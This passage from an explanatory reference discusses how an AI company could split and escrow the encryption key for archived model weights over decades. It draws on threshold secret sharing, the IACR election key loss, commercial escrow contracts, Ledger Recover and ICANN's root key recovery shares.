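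Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira give one example from Franklin County, Idaho, which used ElectionGuard in the 2022 general election. ElectionGuard splits its key with a threshold scheme. The trustees were ordinary citizens using devices that officials had set up, and each device required its trustee's fingerprint. But officials stored the devices in safes that the election administrator controlled, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives in case a device broke. One office therefore held everything, despite the threshold scheme. The criticism carries some weight because the three wrote ElectionGuard's design specification.

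Switzerland's postal service, Swiss Post, took more care by putting its four keys on four machines that run different operating systems, so that a flaw in one system would not expose the keys on the others. This gives less protection against Swiss Post itself, which has authority over all four machines. The cantons that organise the elections hold further keys, which may provide independence from Swiss Post.

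A split key can also end up under one party's control later. Benaloh and colleagues noted that if an election trustee loses a key and the count fails, people will probably blame the organisers instead of the volunteer. The organisers therefore have a strong incentive to quietly obtain copies of all the keys, even if they have no wish to read any votes. An AI company could do the same. If an anxious manager kept a full set of shares in case the outside holders failed, the archive would in effect have a single key again, even if the contracts required the shares to be held separately.

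*A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, similarly argues that when an online service spreads a user's key among several servers, the protection depends entirely on different parties running those servers. Software can set the threshold, but the holders' independence depends on which institutions the owner chooses.

The computer that splits the key is a single point of failure, as it was in Clipper's secure room. The holders can do without one by creating the key jointly. Each holder picks a secret number, splits it with Shamir's scheme, keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. Each holder then adds the share it kept to the shares it received. The totals are shares of a new key, which is the sum of all the secret numbers and which no one has calculated.

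Extending the example above shows why this works. One participant has split 11 into shares that begin 1, 14 and 16. Suppose another splits 9 with the formula 9 + 5x + x², which gives the first three holders 15, 6 and 16. Adding each holder's two shares gives 16, 3 and 15. These three holders can recover the key by combining their totals with the same multipliers as before: 48 − 9 + 15 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 3, the same as 11 + 9.

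Joint creation is harder to get right than ordinary splitting. Benaloh and colleagues showed that one published version, which the voting system Belenios cited as its basis, is insecure if most participants are dishonest. In a three-person example, the last participant waits until the other two have published the public halves of their contributions, then chooses his own so that the combined key is one he already knows. The honest participant's checks all succeed, although the cheat can decrypt everything alone. The usual remedy is to make participants prove that they know their secrets. Belenios included such a proof and was safe. An AI company would have to weigh the brief risk of creating the key on one well-guarded computer against the risk of a subtle mistake in more complicated software.

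### The cryptographers who could not count their votes

Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading conferences in cryptography, voted for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November 2025, according to *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025). The election used Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts ballots in the voter's browser.

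Three trustees each held a part of the decryption material. The association required all three parts to open the result so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or learn the result. The trustees were the members of the election committee, whom IACR (2025) lists as Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung.

When voting closed, two trustees uploaded their part of the decryption, but Yung could not because he had lost his private key and there was no backup. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", annulled the election and started a new one on 21 November with the same candidates. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. For the new vote, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and the association promised clearer written procedures for looking after keys.

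heise online's *WTF* observed that the association had evidently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking itself out. Its voting software, Helios, may also have led it to choose a strict rule. On the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), one of the hosts said that Helios did not yet support a two-out-of-three setting. Bernhard, who works on voting systems, was fairly sure that other programmers had modified it to do so.

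Benaloh and colleagues describe a low-tech way around the problem for systems of this kind. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of her key to the person on her left. Each trustee then holds two of the three keys, so any two trustees together have all three, but one alone can't decrypt anything. This gives a 2-of-3 threshold without polynomials. Holders of Clipper-style exclusive-or shares can pass copies around in the same way.

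The new rule gave up the protection that the old one was designed to provide, since two trustees can now collude. Several readers pointed this out in the comments under Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One of them recommended five trustees and a threshold of three, which would have kept the protection against two colluding trustees and also allowed for two lost keys.

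With the illustrative rates used above, moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 reduces the chance of loss from 27.1% to 2.8% but makes exposure about 58 times as likely. The old 3-of-3 rule is better only if exposure is more than 34 times as bad as loss. That is plausible for an election, because losing the key led to an extra month of voting for the association, whereas nobody can make votes secret again after someone has read them.

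An archive owner who copied the 3-of-3 rule and lost a share would be in a much worse position, because a company cannot recreate the same model by training again, whereas an election can be rerun. Yung also had to keep his key for only about a month, and he was an expert. An archive's shares may have to survive for 50 years with holders who don't know the mathematics behind them.

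## Who could hold the backup keys?

How well a 3-of-5 split works depends on the five people or institutions that hold the shares. An AI company could choose them from among its own officers, law firms, commercial escrow agents, banks, universities and archives, other AI companies and government bodies. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these lose a key or let a thief take one, so the entries in the next two tables are judgements. These judgements assume that each holder keeps one share of the archive key, on paper or metal, in a sealed package.

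| Holder | Technical competence | Insider risk | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's officers | High | High, because some can also reach the ciphertext | They all answer to the same management |
| Law firm | Enough for a sealed package | Moderate, with many staff | It acts on the owner's instructions |
| Escrow agent | Fair to good | Moderate, with few staff | The owner probably pays its fees |
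| Bank vault | Enough for a sealed package | Low, because staff don't know what is in the box | Slight |
| University or national archive | Good at preservation, less used to secret keys | Moderate, with many staff and visitors | Research partners or ministers may want access |
| Another AI company | High | High, because its staff could run the model | Severe, because it competes with the owner |
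| Government body | Varies | Moderate, with vetted staff whom spies target | It may want the model for itself |

| Holder | Legal duty | Jurisdiction | Likely lifespan | What could strike another holder too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's officers | Employment contract | The owner's | Ends with the company | Insolvency, or an order from the chief executive |
| Law firm | Strict duty of confidence to its client | Where it practises | Decades | A flaw in software that many firms use |
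| Escrow agent | Whatever the contract requires | Named in the contract | Decades at best | A merger with another agent |
| Bank vault | To admit the renter and keep others out | Where the branch is | Decades | A fire or flood in the same city |
| University or national archive | Charter or statute, perhaps with a duty to give access | Its home country | Centuries, for some | Political pressure on public institutions |
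| Another AI company | Contract | Its home country | Uncertain | A slump in the AI industry |
| Government body | Statute, which parliament can change | Its own | Long, but agencies get reorganised | A new government that also controls the national archive |

A holder in this position needs little technical skill, since it only has to keep a package dry and give it to the right person. Whoever splits the key, tests the shares and reassembles them needs much more skill. The owner can therefore choose most holders for their honesty, independence and longevity.

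### Evidence on the candidates

The owner's officers know the archive best, but they are also well placed to steal from it. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts about the risks of giving outside testers access to AI models. Their report, which Google supported, lists insiders among the people who might steal enough knowledge to rebuild a model. It cites the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing information about the company's AI data centres.

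A company that kept every share in-house could still give outsiders some assurance. *Proof of retention*, a LessWrong post, proposes that AI companies register a fingerprint of each retired model and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still have the matching file. The post calls this "strictly safer than escrow" because it creates no new copies. It is safer against theft, but the proof would not help anyone restore a model after the company had closed. If the registered file were the ciphertext, a company could also keep publishing valid proofs after losing the archive key.

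Law firms owe their clients strict confidentiality, but many have failed to keep intruders out of their computers. Berg (2026) wrote in early September, in *Quinn Emanuel, McDermott Hit By Data Breaches*, that US firms had suffered dozens of cybersecurity incidents that year. According to Cybernews' *Multiple major US law firms hit by data breaches*, an attacker used deception to gain remote control of a computer at Holland & Knight and accessed files on 14 clients. Another intruder posted documents from Greenberg Traurig on the dark web.

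The country has many thousands of law firms, so dozens of incidents don't mean that a typical firm is likely to be robbed. The firms also reported thefts of computer files, mostly containing personal details such as Social Security numbers. A thief who controlled a firm's computer remotely couldn't take a sheet of paper from a safe, but he might be able to copy a scan of it. The owner should therefore forbid the firm to open the package or copy the share.

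Two law firms may also be less independent than they look. The law firm Wisner Baum (2026) blamed its own breach on a flaw in its SonicWall firewall, which many organizations use. The firm was facing lawsuits over the breach and had a reason to blame a supplier, but such a flaw could expose every key holder using the same firewall.

A lawyer who holds a key share acts on the client's instructions. If the client becomes insolvent, the administrator who takes over would probably inherit the right to instruct its lawyers, and could ask for the share in order to sell the models. The owner could avoid this by putting the share in a trust with a written purpose, so that the lawyer has to follow the trust's terms instead.

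Escrow agents describe their own controls in reassuring terms. EscrowTech's *Understanding Software and Technology Escrows* (2022) promises storage in two secure locations and, as an additional service, copies on discs rated to last more than 1,000 years. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) advises customers to choose a neutral agent certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both companies sell escrow services, and certification shows that an agent has a system for managing risks but doesn't guarantee that it can prevent theft.

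A bank vault offers good physical protection, but the bank won't judge whether a release condition has been met. The backup key is also at risk if the rent goes unpaid, which is quite likely when a company has just collapsed. In many US states, the bank may eventually drill open an unpaid box and pass the contents to the state as unclaimed property.

National archives and old universities have the best record of survival, and archives are used to keeping records closed for a fixed time. The US National Archives, for example, keeps each census closed for 72 years. But archives usually exist to let people read what they hold, and public records laws might apply to a deposited key share unless the agreement or a statute exempted it.

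Hurel and colleagues name states and competitors as the main actors in model theft. They cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have collected answers from OpenAI's models on a large scale to build its own. A rival's conflict of interest would matter less if it held one share of a 3-of-5 split instead of the whole key, because it could not decrypt the weights alone. It would still have a say in whether a competitor's model could be restored.

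Government bodies have secure vaults and usually last a long time, but critics of the Clipper chip distrusted its two key holders because both agencies belonged to the same executive branch as the police. An archive owner who gave one key share to a ministry and another to the same country's national archive would make a similar mistake.

### How an escrow contract works

Commercial escrow grew out of software licensing. A customer that buys a program usually cannot see its source code, the text programmers need to fix or change it. The developer therefore deposits the code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer if the developer goes out of business. The same contracts can cover other secrets, and the escrow agent EscrowTech accepts encryption keys and passwords.

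Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), written for customers of software that runs on the developer's servers, shows how such a contract works:

1. The developer gives the agent the code, passwords and encryption keys within 20 business days, and supplies new ones whenever they change.
2. The agent tests the deposit if either party orders a test. If the deposit is incomplete, the developer has to pay for the test and has 30 days to replace the deposit.
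3. A customer who believes that a release condition has occurred sends the agent a sworn declaration with supporting facts. The agent emails a copy to the developer.
4. The developer has ten business days to certify that the event did not happen or that it has put the problem right. If it doesn't reply, the agent releases the deposit within another ten business days.
5. If the developer objects, either side can ask for an arbitrator, who decides from documents alone whether the event had occurred. The loser pays the arbitrator.

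An archive needs someone to fill the role that the customer has in software escrow, and that may be the hardest role to fill. A business that depends on a program has good reason to watch its developer, pay for tests and demand a release, but a foundation that has agreed to look after retired models in 2060 has much less reason to keep watch before then.

The template's release conditions include insolvency, closing down, failing to support the software, and selling the rights to a buyer who doesn't offer the customer similar protection within 60 days. Insolvency is a doubtful trigger for an archive, because companies often keep operating during bankruptcy and recover. The archive's equivalent of failing to support the software might be missing two yearly tests in a row.

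A vote could also be a release condition. Escrow London's template doesn't include one, but EscrowTech lets the parties choose the conditions, so they could require four of six named trustees to certify that the company had ended. A vote can handle a confusing situation better than a fixed rule can, but a thief could bribe or threaten the trustees.

A split key works somewhat like a vote, because nobody can open the archive until enough holders release their shares. But if five holders have separate contracts, five arbitrators might have to judge the same event, and the archive would stay closed if three of them ruled against release. The owner could have every contract refer disputes to one panel. That would make decisions consistent, but a mistaken or corrupt panel could then order every holder to release its share.

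Escrow agents try to avoid judging disputes. Under an Iron Mountain clause reproduced in the contract database Law Insider, the agent keeps a disputed deposit until both parties give joint instructions, the dispute procedure ends or a court orders its release. Joint instructions are impossible if the owner no longer exists, so an archive's contract should name somebody who can speak for the owner in that case.

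Unanswered claims are another difficulty. In software escrow, a developer that ignores a claim for two weeks has probably gone, and the customer may urgently need the code. An archive can wait, and someone forging a claim would hope for no reply. In 2022, an alert from Amazon took 18 days to reach LastPass's security team, longer than the template's deadline of ten business days. It would be safer for an archive to investigate an unanswered claim before releasing anything.

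EscrowTech also offers a "mandatory release", in which the agent hands over the deposit at once and the parties argue afterwards. If the release was wrong, the customer returns the deposit and pays damages. This makes sense for a bank whose payment software has stopped working, but it would be a bad choice for an archive key, since returning a key does not erase any copies.

Escrow London's contract also invokes section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which protects a customer's licence to intellectual property when a bankrupt owner tries to abandon the contract. A foundation that is only due to inherit an archive might not hold such a licence. While still solvent, the AI company could grant it one limited to preserving the weights.

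If something goes wrong, the escrow agent may owe very little. Escrow London's template contract requires the customer and the developer to cover the agent's losses from any dispute between them. The agent accepts no liability for the security of data sent to it over the internet, and its tests do not guarantee that a deposit is complete or usable. Escode tells customers that an escrow contract sets the financial limits of the agent's responsibility. It charges about £1,400 to £1,850 a year for ordinary storage, so customers could hardly expect it to cover the loss of a model that cost many millions to train.

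### Commercial escrow for AI models

Escrow agents now sell a version of this service for AI systems. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes deposits of model weights, training data and prompts, which the agent releases if the AI vendor fails. Customers can negotiate other release conditions, such as the vendor withdrawing a version they depend on. Escode's list of deposits adds the hardware type and software versions a model needs, which would help anyone restoring it decades later.

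The vendors' claims are broader than the service they document:

| Claim | What the vendor documents |
|---|---|
| Codekeeper holds the models as well as the code, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini under "models" | Its answers to common questions rule out depositing the weights of a model that a customer uses through a provider |
| Codekeeper protects customers against shutdowns like that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Customers can recover the prompts, settings and workflows they built, but must run them on another model |
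| Codekeeper can prove that an AI system rebuilds | Its basic plan includes only monthly checks for missing files, while a dearer plan adds up to four rebuilds a year on supported technology |
| Escode secures model weights | For an application built on another company's model, it lists the keys for access to that model |

Codekeeper's *AI escrow* states the first limit plainly in answer to a direct customer question, but the company's article *What the Fable 5 Shutdown Teaches Every Business That Runs on AI* obscures it by promising daily backups of "your models". A customer can deposit a model it trained itself, but an Anthropic customer cannot deposit Claude.

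A developer such as Anthropic could in principle deposit its weights with Codekeeper or Escode. Neither company names a developer that has done this with a large model, or describes a case in which it released weights to anyone. Such deposits may be confidential, so the companies' record with large models is unknown.

Codekeeper's basic plan costs $599 a month for one AI application, or about $360,000 over 50 years at today's price, so the price would not be an obstacle. But the service is designed for working AI systems, which change constantly, so it copies them every day over connections to customers' online accounts. A retired model doesn't change, and connecting its archive to an outside company's network would give thieves another way in.

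Testing also conflicts with secrecy, because an agent that rebuilds a model to prove that the deposit works has to decrypt the weights, and its staff or computers could then copy them. An archive owner would do better to give the agent one share of the archive key, keep the ciphertext elsewhere, and run the full test on the owner's machines.

### Ledger Recover

The best-documented example of a key split among companies comes from cryptocurrency. Ledger, a French company, makes hardware wallets, small devices that store the secret controlling a person's money. Owners usually back up the secret by writing down a 24-word recovery phrase. Anyone who finds the paper can take the money, and an owner who loses both the paper and the device can never get it back.

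In May 2023, Ledger announced Ledger Recover, an optional paid backup. It explained the design in a series of articles. Ledger's *Part 1* (2023) covers the splitting of the secret, and Ledger's *Part 3* (2023) covers its storage. A backup works as follows:

1. The user approves the backup on the device.
2. A tamper-resistant chip in the device encrypts the secret with a key that is common to all Ledger devices.
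3. The chip splits the encrypted secret into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it.
4. The device sends one share to Ledger, one to Coincover in Britain and one to EscrowTech in the United States, over encrypted connections.
5. Each company's hardware security module encrypts the share again before storing it in a database.

The chip uses a variant of Shamir's scheme that, unlike the basic one, lets holders check that their shares are valid. An archive could use the same variant to test its shares without bringing them together.

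Ledger's *Part 4* (2023) describes two separate identity checks that a user must pass to restore the secret on a new device. Coincover compares an identity document and a new video with a selfie taken at the time of the backup. For Ledger's share, two trained agents at Tessi, a contractor, check the user separately. The user must also give a one-time code that appears only on the new device, so that a thief cannot trick someone into passing the check for the thief's device.

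A user who fails verification can ask for an investigation, which includes a third identity check and a video call in which a specialist looks for signs of coercion. A legal officer may also meet the user in person. An archive owner could likewise give each key holder its own verifier, but a selfie can't identify a company, and after the company closes the holders must verify an event instead of a person.

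The three companies are less independent than their separate locations suggest. Ledger designed the system and coordinates every recovery, and the hardware security modules at the other two companies must prove to the user's device that they are genuine Ledger modules. A flaw in Ledger's design could therefore affect all three shares.

Ledger gave Synacktiv, a French security firm, the source code and 80 working days of its experts' time. According to Ledger's *Part 6* (2023), the firm found vulnerabilities that led Ledger to change the design. One review showed that an attacker who had installed a fake version of Ledger's program on a user's computer could replace the user's identity check with his own and get the secret. Another weakness was that all three databases filed a customer's shares under the same number, so dishonest staff at two companies could have matched them. Ledger switched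 to a different number in each database. This is Ledger's own account, and it gives only examples of what the reviewers found.

Customers' main objection was that the new service showed Ledger's software could send the secret out of the device, even if only in encrypted pieces. They had assumed this was impossible, according to The Block's *Ledger CTO on Recover private key access*. Ledger's support team made matters worse with a since-deleted tweet saying that "it is and always has been possible to write firmware that facilitates key extraction". Firmware is the software built into the device. The team added that users had always trusted Ledger not to release such firmware.

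Ledger replied that it could not extract keys because the user had to approve every action involving them, according to CoinDesk's *Ledger Continues to Defend Recovery System* (2023). Blockworks' *‘There Is No Backdoor,’ Ledger Says in Response to Recover Reactions* reports that Ledger's chief executive, Pascal Gauthier, also said the company did not control all the devices and could not, for example, run automated updates on them, as it could if it had a back door.

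Ledger's current firmware may require the user's approval, but a future version might not. Users who install updates have to trust the people who write and sign them, as they did before Ledger Recover existed. The critics still had a point, because an attacker could try to subvert code already on the device for exporting its secret. But anyone able to get a malicious update signed could probably have written that code.

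Users had other worries, including identity theft. Unchained's *Ledger Cofounder Says Government Could Access Funds on Recover Service* reports that co-founder Éric Larchevêque conceded a government could freeze a customer's money by subpoenaing the companies that held the shares. In *Ledger Recover*, an open letter to customers, Gauthier apologised for how Ledger had announced the service and postponed it until the company had published more of its code. He also pointed out that users could add a separate passphrase that the backup did not include. CoinCover, as the British firm now writes its name, was still marketing the service in 2026.

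An AI company that keeps its archive key in a hardware security module faces the same choice as Ledger. If the device never lets the key out, a thief can't export it, but the company can't escrow it either, and the archive depends on the device and any duplicates the maker allows. If the device can export the key, whoever controls that function can take it. The company could reduce the risk by generating the key on an offline computer, splitting it there, loading a copy into the module with export permanently disabled, and then destroying the computer's storage. The key would then be copied out only once, in front of witnesses, and nobody could export it from the module later.

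## How can backup keys stay safe for decades as holders change?

A split key becomes less safe every year that nobody maintains it. Suppose each of five holders has a 0.5% chance per year of losing a share, perhaps in a fire or an office move. The chance that a given share is lost within 30 years is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. A 3-of-5 key can't be recovered once three shares are missing, which has a probability of about 2.2%.

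If somebody checks the shares every year and replaces the missing ones, the owner loses the key only when three holders fail in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 800,000 each year, or about 0.004% over 30 years. Less frequent checks give figures in between:

| How often somebody replaces missing shares | Chance of loss in 30 years | Chance of loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.2% | 7.6% |
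| Every ten years | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Every five years | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| Every year | 0.004% | 0.006% |

These figures are this reference's own arithmetic. The yearly rate is invented, and the sums treat the holders' accidents as independent.

Even a check every ten years removes about 85% of the 30-year risk of loss, but someone has to keep checking. If the owner checks every year but goes out of business in year 15 with no successor, the chance of loss by year 30 is about 0.34%, roughly 90 times what it would be if the yearly checks had continued.

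The risk of theft accumulates in the same way, because a thief can copy one share in 2030, another in 2041 and a third in 2055. If he has a 0.5% chance per year of copying each share, he has a 2.2% chance of having copied at least three of the five after 30 years. Yearly checks don't reduce this risk, because the holders still have their shares and nobody sees a reason to replace them.

### Refreshing the shares

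In 1995, Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung published a way to make old shares useless, which they called proactive secret sharing. Yung is the cryptographer who lost his election key 30 years later. The holders periodically do the following:

1. Each holder splits the number zero with Shamir's scheme, using new random numbers.
2. Each holder keeps one share of that zero and sends one to each of the others.
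3. Everyone checks that the shares they received come from a split of zero.
4. Each holder adds all these shares of zero to their old share of the key. The total is their new share.
5. Each holder destroys the old share and the shares of zero.

Adding zero to the key leaves it unchanged, so the new shares rebuild the same key and the owner doesn't have to change the ciphertext. Without the check in step 3, a dishonest holder could split 5 instead of 0. The shares would then rebuild a different key, which wouldn't open the archive.

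Take the 3-of-5 split of 11 from earlier, and suppose that one holder splits zero with the formula 5x + x². As before, only remainders after division by 17 count:

| Holder | Old share | Share of zero | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 3 |

The other holders would add zeros of their own in the same way. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can still recover the key with their usual multipliers: 21 − 33 + 6 = −6, and adding 17 gives 11. But a thief who copied the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and now robs holder 3 gets 3 − 42 + 6 = −33, and adding 34 gives 1 instead of 11. He doesn't know which share of zero holder 3 added, so all 17 possible keys remain equally likely.

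A thief therefore has to collect three shares between one refresh and the next. Yearly refreshes reduce his chance of doing so within 30 years from 2.2% to 0.004%.

The 1995 paper also describes how to replace a lost share without rebuilding the key. Suppose holder 4 has lost the new share, 9. Holders 1, 2 and 3 jointly choose a random mask that is zero at x = 4, such as (x − 4)(x + 1). They add its values to their own shares and send the results, 1, 5 and 2, to a new holder 4. The new holder calculates the value at x = 4 as 1 − 15 + 6 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17. The mask doesn't change the value at x = 4, but it hides the other three shares and the key.

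### What refreshing cannot do

Holders have to destroy their old shares after each refresh. If three shares from 2026 survive in drawers or on backup tapes, anyone who finds them in 2056 can rebuild the key, no matter how many times the shares have been refreshed since.

Holders cannot prove that they have destroyed every copy of a share. A former holder who kept only his last share can do little with it if the others from that period destroyed theirs. But three former holders who secretly kept their shares from a period when they all served could rebuild the key together. Refreshing therefore protects well against burglars but less well against dishonest holders.

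Refreshing also works better for shares kept on computers than for shares kept in vaults. The 1995 design was for networked machines that could refresh their shares every day or week. Holders who keep shares on paper would have to take them out of the vault and type them into a computer each time. If every refresh carried a 0.1% chance that bad software would expose all the shares, refreshing every year would raise a thief's chance of success over 30 years to about 2.9%, which is worse than never refreshing. Refreshing every five years would give about 0.6%. An archive that keeps its shares on paper should probably refresh them every five or ten years, and whenever a holder leaves.

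### How ICANN backs up the internet's root key

The best-documented backup key split among changing holders protects the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into computers' numeric addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures ends at a single key pair, the root key signing key. ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this pair. Software around the world keeps a copy of the public half, which ICANN (2026) calls the trust anchor, and checks signatures against it.

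ICANN's IANA team keeps the secret half of the DNS root zone's key signing key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites on opposite sides of the United States. Each site also has backups encrypted under a separate recovery key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), seven volunteers each hold a share of the recovery key. Any five shares can rebuild it, and nobody may hold the whole key. The volunteers, called recovery key share holders, come from the internet's technical community and must not be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

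The seven recovery holders have no routine work, unlike the 14 other volunteers who help staff use the modules at regular ceremonies. Each holder keeps a smart card safe in case every module fails. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests a safe deposit box at the holder's local bank. Once a year, each holder sends IANA a photograph of the card with a secret phrase that IANA has supplied, to show that the photograph is recent.

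A photograph shows that the sealed bag exists but not that the card inside works. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, holders are therefore meant to travel to a ceremony every five years so that staff can test or update the cards. But Kim Davies, who heads the IANA team, said at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) that the holders had not brought their cards back since 2010, and that the pandemic had stopped a planned test. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists a reissue of all the cards in April 2024, nearly 14 years after the first ceremony.

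Davies also told the workshop that any four of the seven shares would be enough, although the written policy requires five. He may just have misspoken. But if the head of the system can get the number wrong, an archive's owner should write the threshold on the packages, since the people who open them may never have met anyone who set up the split.

A 5-of-7 split protects secrecy but makes the key somewhat harder to recover. If each share had a 0.5% chance of being lost each year and none were replaced, the owner would have about a 6% chance of losing the key within 30 years, nearly three times the chance with a 3-of-5 split. IANA accepts one missing share and starts planning a new split if more are lost.

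### Finding Dan Kaminsky's share

One of the original seven holders was Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher whose discoveries had helped make the case for signing the root. He died in April 2021. Holders were supposed to keep their shares in a private place, and neither IANA nor his family knew where his was.

IANA had no emergency contact for Kaminsky. Davies's team waited a few weeks, then found his relatives through interviews they were giving to the press. The relatives referred the team to a lawyer, who first had to check whether the request was genuine. Kaminsky's parents knew about his role and were keen to help.

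Kaminsky's share was not among his belongings in San Francisco. His family and IANA concluded that it was probably in a safe deposit box in New York, but they didn't know which bank. Settling his estate took many months. Eventually his family flew to New York, and the bank drilled the box open. The share was inside, still in the tamper-evident bag from 2010. Davies collected it in San Francisco and took it to ICANN's offices in Los Angeles. IANA's ceremony list shows that a new holder took over the seat in May 2022, about 13 months after Kaminsky's death.

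IANA could have managed without the share, because six others remained. Davies explained that making a new set would have required all seven holders to travel, which the pandemic prevented. He thought that holders should name a next of kin and perhaps leave clues to where their share is, or that IANA should treat a dead holder's share as gone.

Steve Crocker, a former chairman of ICANN, suggested that each holder write down where they keep their share, encrypt the note and split its key among several people. This would have saved months of searching without letting any one person find the shares. IANA's later *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) takes a simpler approach and makes holders responsible for providing records of where they keep their shares. Such records help in an emergency, but a complete list would also help a thief find the shares.

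Crocker also doubted the numbers. He had once roughly calculated that making both collusion and absence as unlikely as a system's designers might want would take far more than seven holders. He pointed out that ICANN had a decade of experience with absent holders but no data on collusion. An archive owner choosing a threshold also lacks data on collusion.

Davies himself wondered whether the recovery scheme was useful, because the backups are kept in the same buildings as the modules they back up, and few disasters would destroy every module but spare the backups. An archive owner can avoid this problem by keeping copies of the ciphertext far from the machines that normally use the archive key.

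### How often holders change

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held a share. Four of the seven recovery seats changed hands between 2010 and 2026, once because of a death, so 11 people have been holders. At that rate of four changes in 112 seat-years, an archive with five individual holders would see about nine changes in 50 years.

Smart Energy Code Company, which administers the rules for Britain's smart meters, asked energy firms in *Key Custodian Nominations* (2019) to nominate new holders of its recovery shares because earlier ones had left or retired. IANA prepares for departures by keeping 12 vetted volunteers in reserve. This practice would be worth copying, especially if the weights' owner chooses the reserves while it still exists and can vet them.

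If a retiring holder passes a card to a successor without a refresh, two people have had access to the same share. The same is true if a reissue only writes the existing shares to new cards. By year 50, an archive with nine such changes would have had 14 holders, and any three who had held different shares and kept copies could open it.

### A signing key can be replaced

ICANN's backup would be a poor model for an archive if the owner copied it without noticing how easily ICANN can do without the key. In October 2026, it replaced the key altogether. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and its list of ceremonies give these dates:

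| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes the new public half alongside the old one |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of the old key from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old secret half |

The switch appears to have gone well. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the switch as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports of problems on some systems. IANA plans to generate the next key on 30 April 2027.

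Revocation works because a signature is useful only if someone accepts it. Once software has dropped the old key from its list, a thief with the secret half can still sign things, but up-to-date computers will reject them. Losing the key is also survivable. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) has staff generate and publish a new key if every module has failed and the recovery holders are unavailable. Computers that missed the announcement might have trouble for a while, but losing the old key would not destroy any information.

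The owner of an archive key can't revoke it. A thief who has the key and the ciphertext can decrypt the weights on his own machine, without anyone else accepting the key. If the owner loses the key, a new one can't decrypt the existing ciphertext. IANA forbids its staff to archive old root keys and destroys them soon after retiring them, but an archive owner has to keep a key usable for as long as the ciphertext matters.

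### When an escrow agent merges or closes

Institutions usually outlast their employees, but they change owners. In 2021, NCC Group, whose escrow business was later renamed Escode, bought Iron Mountain's software escrow business. A customer who had given one key share to each company to keep the shares independent would have ended up with both held by NCC Group.

If two agents in a 3-of-5 split merge and keep their shares in one vault, the odds of loss and theft become those of a 2-of-3 split. With a 0.5% yearly chance of failure and no repairs, the 30-year chance of loss rises from 2.2% to 5.3%, and the chance of theft rises by the same amount. The yearly check should therefore cover who owns each agent as well as whether the share is still there.

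A contract can require an escrow agent to give several months' notice before it is sold, and let the owner withdraw the agent's key share. The agent or its new parent may still have a copy, but refreshing the shares with a replacement holder makes that copy useless as long as the other holders destroy their old shares. The owner can then keep the same archive key, which it would have to change if the agent had held the complete key.

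If an escrow agent becomes insolvent, its administrator may sell the customer contracts to another firm, return the deposits, or leave them in a warehouse until the rent runs out. The staff who knew what was in the package will probably be gone. The owner should label the package with a contact address and reference number, but not what it opens. The owner should also treat any share that passes through an insolvency as both lost and exposed, even if it turns up later with its seal intact.

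If the owner closes before the agent does, nobody may be left to receive the agent's notice. The remaining holders would then need the authority to appoint a replacement and the money to pay for it.

### Hardware and encryption also age

The hardware security modules that store the DNS root key need replacing more often than their holders. IANA brought one into service at its eastern site in May 2019 and destroyed it in April 2026. At that pace, an archive would need about seven generations of modules in 50 years. IANA also had to abandon a root key it generated in 2023 because the modules had reached the end of their manufacturer's support and the key would have outlasted them (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). An archive cannot abandon its key when its modules become obsolete, so it has to be able to move the key from each generation of modules to the next.

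Safes can fail too. Kühne describes how, shortly before the pandemic, technicians needed about 20 hours over two days to drill open a safe for a root key ceremony because the drilling triggered the lock's anti-burglary mechanisms.

The encryption protecting an escrowed key may weaken over time more than any other part of the system. Owners often encrypt a copy of the archive key with the escrow agent's public key before sending it. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems and derive the private key from the public key. No publicly known machine is large enough yet, but a thief could copy the encrypted key today and decrypt it later if one is built.

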